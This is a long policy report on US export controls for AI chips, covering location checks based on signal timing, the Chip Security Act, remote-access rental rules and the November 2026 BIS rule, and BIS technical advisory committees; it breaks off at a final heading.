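The proposal reached Congress through people who could follow the engineering. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, worked for more than twenty years as a particle physicist at Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, where he also designed chips. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, as the sponsor and Foster first among seven others, though news reports sometimes give the impression that the bill is Foster's. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the act, calls Foster the bill's co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican,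 introduced a matching bill.

### What a round trip can prove

Satellite positioning does not solve the problem. The signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
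3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time.

The random number stops anyone from recording an old answer and playing it back. The signature stops another computer nearby from answering in the chip's place, as long as the key has never left the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be farther away than:

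maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so in 10 milliseconds it covers 3,000 kilometres, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed:

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Greatest distance through fibre |
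|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

The fibre figures are closer to what usually happens, but they are safe to use only if the signal travelled through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a regulator who wants a result that will stand up in a dispute should use the middle column.

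Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the landmark is across the water in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is in neither place. A chip that is actually in Johor should easily reply in time, since the signal needs less than a millisecond to travel.

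A reply after 30 milliseconds proves very little about where a chip is, because it could come from Shenzhen or from Johor on a congested network. Anyone can delay a signal, but nobody can make it arrive earlier than physics allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. If every reply is slow, the regulator has a reason to ask questions.

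The measured delay includes the time the chip spends signing its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the landmark, which hardly matters in Malaysia but matters a great deal near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, and light can travel there and back in 0.93 milliseconds. Confirming that a chip in Hanoi is outside China therefore requires a landmark in or near the city and a total delay, including signing and network time, of less than 0.93 milliseconds.

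Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre it is in within a city.

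The check would cost little compared with the trade it is meant to stop. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that developing and distributing the new firmware, the software built into the chip, might cost under $1 million. IAPS also estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google as landmarks.

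The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the security of the key and the accuracy of the landmarks. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer the test from somewhere else, and a landmark that reported a false position would give a false result. Regulators would also have to decide how often to check, since an operator could move a chip between tests. A chip that stays in Johor can pass every test while its owner rents it to a customer in China over the internet, so remote access needs a different kind of rule.

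### What the bill requires

The bill changed considerably between its introduction on 15 May 2025 and its approval in committee in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the committee's version.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
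| What exporters must use | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one |
| On-site audits enough? | No | Yes, if the Commerce Department accepts them |

The committee's version requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It could choose audits, companies' own attestations or timed replies. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged" to show where it goes, which is more than the committee's version requires.

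The requirement applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The bill as introduced also required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. That duty would help in a case like Megaspeed, where a seller became suspicious before it had any proof.

The most important technical words in the committee's version may be "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which limit the Commerce Department to techniques that exist on the day the Act becomes law. Critics of the original deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. Under this wording, the department could not demand such a change within a year, but it could probably demand new firmware if existing chips already contain the necessary key. James Petrie,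 a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows they do. The wording would also seem to exclude a much better technique invented six months after enactment.

Rehman, who writes that she has no legal training, noticed a procedural weakness in the text. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced, so an operator who knows the date can hide violations beforehand.

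Even a small random check can detect missing chips. If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre are missing, an inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has only a 4 per cent chance of finding them all present (0.9³⁰). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the inspector has to check about 300 to have a similar chance of detecting the loss. These figures don't hold if the operator chooses the chips or can borrow replacements before the visit.

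Reports differ on how the bill got through committee. The congressional record, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to send its amended version to the full House. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week before the vote, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent.

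The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Leaders expected to release the package's text within days, and negotiators may have changed the wording again.

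Scott also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A firmer ban gives Chinese buyers more reason to pay smugglers, so it makes sense to pair the ban with location checks. In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that Washington would keep wanting to.

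### Kill switches and back doors

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner turn a chip off, and a back door gives an outsider hidden access to it. Reber argued that either would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

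Security specialists have long experience with this problem. In 1993, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the keys. Within a year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to defeat the recovery feature. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen leading specialists, argued that giving governments special access to encrypted messages makes systems more complicated and creates attractive targets for thieves. The paper is about access to people's communications, though, and a chip that signs a random number gives nobody access to its data.

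Nvidia's statement makes more sense as an answer to proposals other than the committee's bill:

| Proposal | What the chip would do | Could an outsider stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licensing, January 2024 | Work until its licence runs out | Yes, by refusing a new licence |
| IAPS's location check, 2024 | Sign a timed reply | No |
| Foster's plan, early May 2025 | Prove its location, and start only if properly licensed | Yes |
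| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Prove its location | Not required |
| Committee version, March 2026 | Depends on the mechanism chosen | Not required |

Foster described his plan to Reuters about ten days before Huizenga introduced the bill. The plan included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill dropped that requirement but directed the government to study further mechanisms, including ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. An engineer could reasonably read that as a study of kill switches. Transformer is right that the bill did not require a kill switch, but Nvidia had some reason to worry about what might come next.

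Supporters were proposing something much narrower, in which a chip would confirm its identity using security features that customers already relied on. The kill-switch objection fails against this proposal because the landmark server cannot control the chip. Some security risk remains, because new firmware can contain mistakes and a central list of where thousands of advanced chips are would be valuable to a spy.

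The Chinese government did not distinguish between the proposals either. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' call for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia published its denial five days later. Beijing already had good reasons to favour Chinese chips, so it is hard to know how much the bill contributed to its later restrictions on the H20 and H200.

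Technical measures cannot fully resolve Beijing's complaint. Nvidia's data-centre chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which protects them from tampering but requires customers to trust Nvidia and the government that regulates it. Whether or not Congress passes the Act, a Chinese buyer can't easily prove that a future update will not disable the chip. Independent experts could examine the location-check code and confirm that it does nothing else, which would probably reassure buyers in Malaysia or Brazil more than buyers in China.

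### What Nvidia's own software changes

The industry's other main objection was that the technology might not work. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups asked Congress to commission a full review of the technology's feasibility before legislating. In March 2026, the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

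However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions that "of course" they could track chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked it to confirm his account. The association may also have been thinking of its other members, whose chips may lack the features that Nvidia's have.

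By then, Nvidia was already offering customers a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. It uses information from the server and the delay in its communications to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first congressional hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

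The tool covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. But 100,000 is less than a tenth of Nvidia's estimated 2024 output of H20 chips alone. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement.

Catching smugglers is also harder than letting willing customers prove where their chips are. A shell company that plans to relabel its servers and disappear will not install Fleet Intelligence, and it may not be a neocloud. Nvidia could notice that a customer had never connected its chips and stop selling to it, but Nvidia would already have delivered the first shipment. If the Act required every exported chip to report within a fixed time after delivery, a missing report would alert BIS too. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department decide whether to require this.

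## Rented computing power: customer checks and the November 2026 rule

A company that rents AI chips can do nearly everything with them that an owner can. Its engineers connect over the internet, install their own software, load their data and copy out the model weights when training ends. They can't move the chips, and the data-centre operator can cut them off, but these limits hardly matter to a team that needs 2,000 H100s for two months. Export law developed to control things that cross borders, and a chip in Malaysia doesn't cross a border when an engineer in Beijing uses it.

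For almost 18 years, BIS generally treated the use of rented computing power as outside its rules. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion was reasonable when companies mostly rented servers for websites and databases, and it came more than 13 years before the first broad US limits on AI chips.

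Those limits made the rules look odd. From November 2023, a Chinese company's office in Malaysia needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent thousands of them from a nearby data centre without one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held training data for about 300 servers their employer had rented there. At eight chips each, the servers had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

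### Checking customers as banks do

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that renting out computing power could give governments more control than selling chips. They pointed out that nobody can recall a chip after selling it, whereas a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They proposed that the US government require cloud companies, like banks, to establish who their customers are, keep records and report any that are high-risk.

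The checks would apply only above a threshold that the government would adjust as the technology changed, so most customers would never notice them. A customer could still hide behind a shell company, as people do with bank accounts. It could also split its work among several providers so that no single provider saw all of it. A government that received all the providers' reports could add them up, but only for providers under its jurisdiction. Egan and Heim therefore wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes.

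*Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, examines how much a provider can learn about its customers' work without reading their data. Heim and Egan wrote it with six colleagues, including Noa Zilberman, who studies computer hardware and networks at Oxford, and the political scientist Robert Trager. They concluded that providers already hold most of the information needed to judge what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computation it takes.

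A provider can estimate how much computation a customer performed with the hardware formula that the European Commission later used. The provider's bills contain every term in the formula except the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A customer that rents 2,048 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 1.05 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or about 4 × 10^24 if the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

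Network traffic and electricity use reveal what kind of work a customer is running. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in regular bursts, draw a lot of power for weeks and communicate little with the outside world. During inference, when a model answers users' questions, the chips receive small requests whose number rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its training generating attempts, which looks like inference. A customer could also disguise its work with fake traffic, though this would waste chip time it was paying for.

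### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks on 29 January 2024. The proposal combined orders from two presidents. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Donald Trump had ordered identity checks to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

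American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. If a foreign customer trained a model large enough to help with serious cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days. The report would have contained information that a provider has in its own records and some that it would have to ask for:

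| Information in the report | Would a provider already have it? |
|---|---|
| Name, address and means of payment | Yes, though it may not have verified them |
| Internet addresses the customer connects from | Yes |
| Main type of chip used | Yes |
| Start and expected end of the training run | Roughly, from the rental contract |
| Estimated number of operations | Only an upper limit |
| How the customer protects the model weights | No |

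Identity checks on every foreign customer are expensive, and a cloud company could reasonably object that honest customers would move to foreign competitors that asked fewer questions. The proposal also did not cover a Malaysian company that bought its own chips and rented them to Chinese customers, because that company was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. Egan and Heim's scheme had the same gap, but its threshold would have exempted small customers from the checks.

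The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reports on model training lost their legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The department could still have gone ahead with the identity checks, because they were based on Trump's own 2021 order.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove the legal obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, would add remote access to that list. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House passed another version in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

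*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The article linked the study to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to this legal gap.

Chinese companies tried to rent chips abroad before the law changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November that relied on three unnamed people. They said that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity overseas and that smaller AI laboratories were considering Southeast Asia. The companies feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just left Nvidia, would help the bill pass.

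BIS published its own rule four days later. The bill was still not law on 4 December, when Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published *No Red Flags* on the website of their research firm, SemiAnalysis, and listed the bill among legislation "on the way".

### How BIS acted without the new law

The November rule restricts remote access indirectly, through a licence requirement on chips, although a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes it as treating remote access as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent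 company is based in one of those places. Officials review applications case by case.

The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for local customers and takes on a Chinese customer a year later. The EAR define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use or user, so the operator needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same rack. Morrison Foerster note that this also applies to an operator that had no part in the original export.

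They also point out that this control has no minimum level of American content. Under the EAR, American parts usually don't count if they make up a small enough share of a foreign-made product's value. Under this control, controlled chips count however small their share, so a manufacturer can't escape it by building them into a larger system.

Whether the new restrictions apply depends mostly on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but they also cover a data centre in Norway that serves a Chinese company.

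A data centre in Texas is different because moving chips there from a warehouse in California is neither an export nor a transfer, which under the EAR can happen only within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues observe that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to restrict this remote use, which is probably the strongest practical reason for passing it now.

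The rule also reintroduces customer checks indirectly, because the licence requirement depends on what companies know. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoided finding out. Sellers, operators and foreign foundries therefore have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Singaporean start-up with three employees that wants 5,000 H100s should prompt questions about who is behind it.

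### Recommendation systems and the five countries

Companies don't need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows to each user. Bureau of Industry and Security officials judged that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help companies such as ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations.

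Providers will find it hard to check what a customer's model is for. Recommendation systems run on the same chips as language models, and companies increasingly build both from the same basic design, the transformer. Traffic and power use can help a provider distinguish training from inference, but they would reveal little about a model's purpose. The provider would have to inspect the customer's software or rely on a promise in the contract, and a customer could train something else on the same chips the following week.

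Separately from the rules on renting, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers may therefore have to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia needs one only if it knowingly supplies Chinese customers above the threshold.

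The department also warned that it might restrict exports to the United States from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or give those countries a worse status under the export rules.

### What 12 million TPP can do

A volume of computing power is "significant" above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. Dividing that by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide before the requirement applies:

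| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Their combined speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,840 | 757 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 5.0 × 10^17 |

Measuring the limit in TPP avoids the ambiguity between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds in Biden's 2023 order. But the last row shows that a customer who trains at 16 bits on GB300s gets a third less computing power within the same limit, because Nvidia designed the chip to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers and exporters must use its highest TPP score.

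The new limit is low. The 2023 order's cluster threshold was about 130 times higher, and even the diffusion framework's yearly allowance for small orders, 26.9 million TPP (Faegre Drinker, 2025), was more than twice as high. Renting 757 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year. The chips draw a little under a megawatt before cooling, so nobody could find them by looking for a large building with its own power supply.

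At 40 per cent of peak speed, 757 H100s take about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold for the most capable models, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. If the government had wanted only to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad, it could have set the limit many times higher and exempted far more customers.

Smaller jobs fit easily within the limit. In about five months, 757 chips could supply all the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3, and fine-tuning usually takes much less. The chips could also run a finished model. With the 70-gigabyte model used earlier to compare the H20 and H100, 94 servers with eight H100s each could hold 10,000-token conversations for about 16,000 users at once. That is enough for a successful business product but not for a chatbot with tens of millions of users.

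The threshold seems aimed at any Chinese company that wants to do serious AI work abroad, whether training models or serving customers. The rule's stated purpose supports this reading because it refers to the "training or running" of advanced models, although the rule's summary mentions only training. The exemption for recommendation systems also makes more sense with a low threshold, since online shops would not need an exemption from a limit of 100,000 H100s.

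A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project. A company would need 133 unconnected data centres to rent 100,000 H100s without any provider exceeding the limit.

The control covers chips classified under 3A090, and the H20 is not one of them. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent as many H20s as it liked in Malaysia. This gap matters more if Washington wants to restrict inference as well as training.

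The rental limit is stranger when compared with the licences for direct sales. BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries in China, about 200 times the number of H200s that a Malaysian data centre can now rent to Tencent without a licence. Officials reviewed those sales case by case and will review rentals the same way, so the two policies don't legally contradict each other. But an official worried about what Tencent does with its chips would usually prefer that it rent them in Malaysia, because the operator there can switch them off.

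### When several data centres count as one

The new control adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which the 2023 order did not do. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities "networked to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

An engineer would mainly ask how fast the connection is. Chips in two cities can work on one training run only if they exchange results quickly enough, or if the developers use methods that exchange them less often. The earlier thresholds included a network speed for roughly this reason. The new test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on what the network does, and large cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between sites so that customers don't notice when a site fails.

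Suppose such a company rents 150 H100s to Chinese customers in each of six countries. No site comes close to the limit, but the 900 chips have a combined score of 14.3 million. If the sites are linked, the company needs a licence, even though it would be hard to train a single model across all six. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from everyone else's.

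Their advice seems to assume that an operator must add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers. The government's explanation is less clear, since it refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Two unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre would exceed the limit together but not separately. If they are counted together, the second start-up's order could require the operator to apply for a licence that also affects the first.

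A customer can stay under the limit by splitting its rentals among providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, each rental is under the limit and no provider knows about the other nine. Training one model across all ten sites would be difficult over ordinary internet connections, but inference would be easy because each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer its own users. Only a government that collected customer records from all ten providers, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, could detect the pattern.

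### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The November rule also includes claims about data centres that already served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable". Wiley say that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access. A lot of money depends on who is right, because civil penalties under the Export Control Reform Act can reach twice the value of a transaction, and large clusters cost billions.

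An argument that such rentals were already illegal before the new rule would have to start from the November 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, which the new rule describes as covering chips "for" such companies. If an operator built a cluster to a Chinese customer's specifications and leased all of it to that customer for five years, an official could argue that the chips had been for that customer all along. But the EAR define an end user as someone who both receives and uses an item, and a tenant uses chips without receiving them.

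BIS's own guidance makes the stricter view harder to defend. In May 2025, it warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers, if the suppliers knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS would have had little reason to add that condition if every large rental to a Chinese company already required a licence.

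When BIS confirmed the 2023 requirement a year later, it added that data centres which might have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A loophole is normally something the law allows, so a company accused of illegal rentals would probably quote his statement in its defense, although it is not legal evidence.

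Operators that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual, because ignoring a licence requirement normally leads to a fine or prosecution. The drafters may have doubted that continuing a service counts as a new transfer. The threat could still work, because an operator that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

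### The first reactions

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

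It is hard to say how much of this comes from the limit on renting. A non-American company in Johor now needs a licence for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers, so shipments there would have slowed anyway. The rule allowed goods already in transit on 19 November to arrive by 21 December, on certain conditions, but that does not help a customer whose servers were still in the factory.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run them overseas. This is plausible because a company can divide inference among many small, unconnected sites, but the forecast assumes the laboratories have enough chips in China. Nanos and colleagues think more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are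 newer models that use more power.

Their public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. This is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but it can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt total, which also relies on private data.

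If the estimate is roughly right, the limit on renting will slow Chinese developers less than its low threshold suggests, and checks on where chips go will matter more. The threshold may still change, as BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting in particular on the 12 million figure and the way the rule adds up linked data centres.

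## Where export-control officials get hardware expertise

An engineer who thinks 12 million is the wrong limit for rented computing power has until 19 January 2027 to tell BIS. Anyone can comment, but the rule is already in force, so a comment can only affect a later version. While officials are still drafting a limit, they learn about chips from the people in the first five rows of this table:

| Source | What they know best | Whom they answer to | How their advice reaches a rule |
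|---|---|---|---|
| Company experts on advisory committees | Designs, product plans, manufacturing | Their employers | Closed meetings with officials |
| Research institutes | Public specifications and the likely effects of a limit | Their boards and donors | Reports, briefings, staff who take government jobs |
| Commercial analysts | Prices, shipments, news from suppliers | Paying subscribers | Articles that officials read |
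| BIS staff | Existing rules and past licence applications | The Commerce Secretary | They normally write the text |
| Engineers at the Energy and Defense departments | Supercomputers, weapons, secret intelligence | Their own departments | Comments on drafts and licence applications |
| Public commenters | Their own business or research | Whoever they represent | Written comments, often after the rule takes effect |

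### The committee for chips and computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally consults companies through technical advisory committees. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC), which helped BIS rewrite its definition of chip performance in 2023, covers electronics, computers and telecommunications. BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025), issued under the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 60 members and dismiss them at any time. Members advise on technical specifications, what foreign competitors can supply and changes to the control list, but BIS doesn't have to follow their advice.

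Members must be able to qualify for a Secret clearance. They receive no pay and cover their own travel, and industry members can serve no more than four years in a row. The committee costs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) an estimated $53,182 a year, including about a third of one employee's time. A BIS employee approves every agenda and can end any meeting. The member list on the BIS page *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* reads only "Coming soon", so an outsider can't look up which chip companies have a seat.

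ISTAC has also made proposals of its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting*, the agenda for the public part of its meeting on 30 October 2024 included a talk on oscilloscopes and a summary of the committee's proposals for the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their lists of controlled goods.

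US law lets officials close an advisory committee session when early disclosure would likely undermine a planned measure, or to protect trade secrets. A Chinese buyer who heard about a coming limit on chips would stock up before it took effect, and a company won't describe its next processor in public. The company may not say much in a closed session either, since its competitors can also be committee members.

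### Fewer meetings and a shorter list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scheduled four meetings of its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) for 2025, but at most two took place. The calendar in BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* shows that the bureau cancelled the February and October meetings and moved the July meeting to late August. It also cancelled all six meetings that its other committees had planned between mid-October and December. A government shutdown that lasted until 12 November probably explains most of these six cancellations, but not the one in December.

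The public sessions almost disappeared too. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported in September that the five most recent had each lasted less than a minute, with every outside line muted. Judging by the calendar, ISTAC's August meeting was one of them. The change followed a June meeting where a BIS employee told the audience about an unpublished rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had already told his staff in March to limit their conversations with companies.

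Matthew Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than thirty years and became a trade lawyer, said the only other regular forum for this kind of exchange was written comments. Another former official remembered useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had simply dialled in. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, was less sure the sessions had mattered, because senior officials rarely came. In June she had asked BIS to replace the AI diffusion rule or formally revoke it, but never got an answer.

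Losing the public sessions probably hurt exporters who wanted guidance more than it hurt officials who wanted to understand chips, because the sensitive technical discussions were already closed. Losing ISTAC itself would be more serious. The older *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page lists six committees. A newer page with the same title lists two, for emerging technology and deregulation, and neither has a meeting scheduled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page has no members or description yet.

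BIS doesn't appear to have announced what happened to ISTAC. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* still lists it, and its charter is valid until June 2027 unless someone ends it sooner. The committee may be dissolved, dormant or just missing from a web page.

The emerging technology committee may have survived because Congress requires it by law. Its meeting on 2 June 2026 was scheduled to include 15 minutes for the public and six and a half hours of closed session on possible changes to export controls (Federal Register, 2026). Its new charter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), requires members to obtain a Top Secret clearance or the Energy Department's equivalent and to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Officials can therefore show them intelligence that an ISTAC member with a Secret clearance can't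 see. But many chip designers can't join because they are not American citizens, and the committee's 50 seats also have to cover biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, has proposed a different kind of committee, with equal numbers of national security experts, industry specialists and academics. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), would require one for computing and seven for other subjects. BIS would have to publish the members' names and send Congress the minutes within 30 days. McCaul included similar provisions in an amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June.

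### When the expert sells the chip

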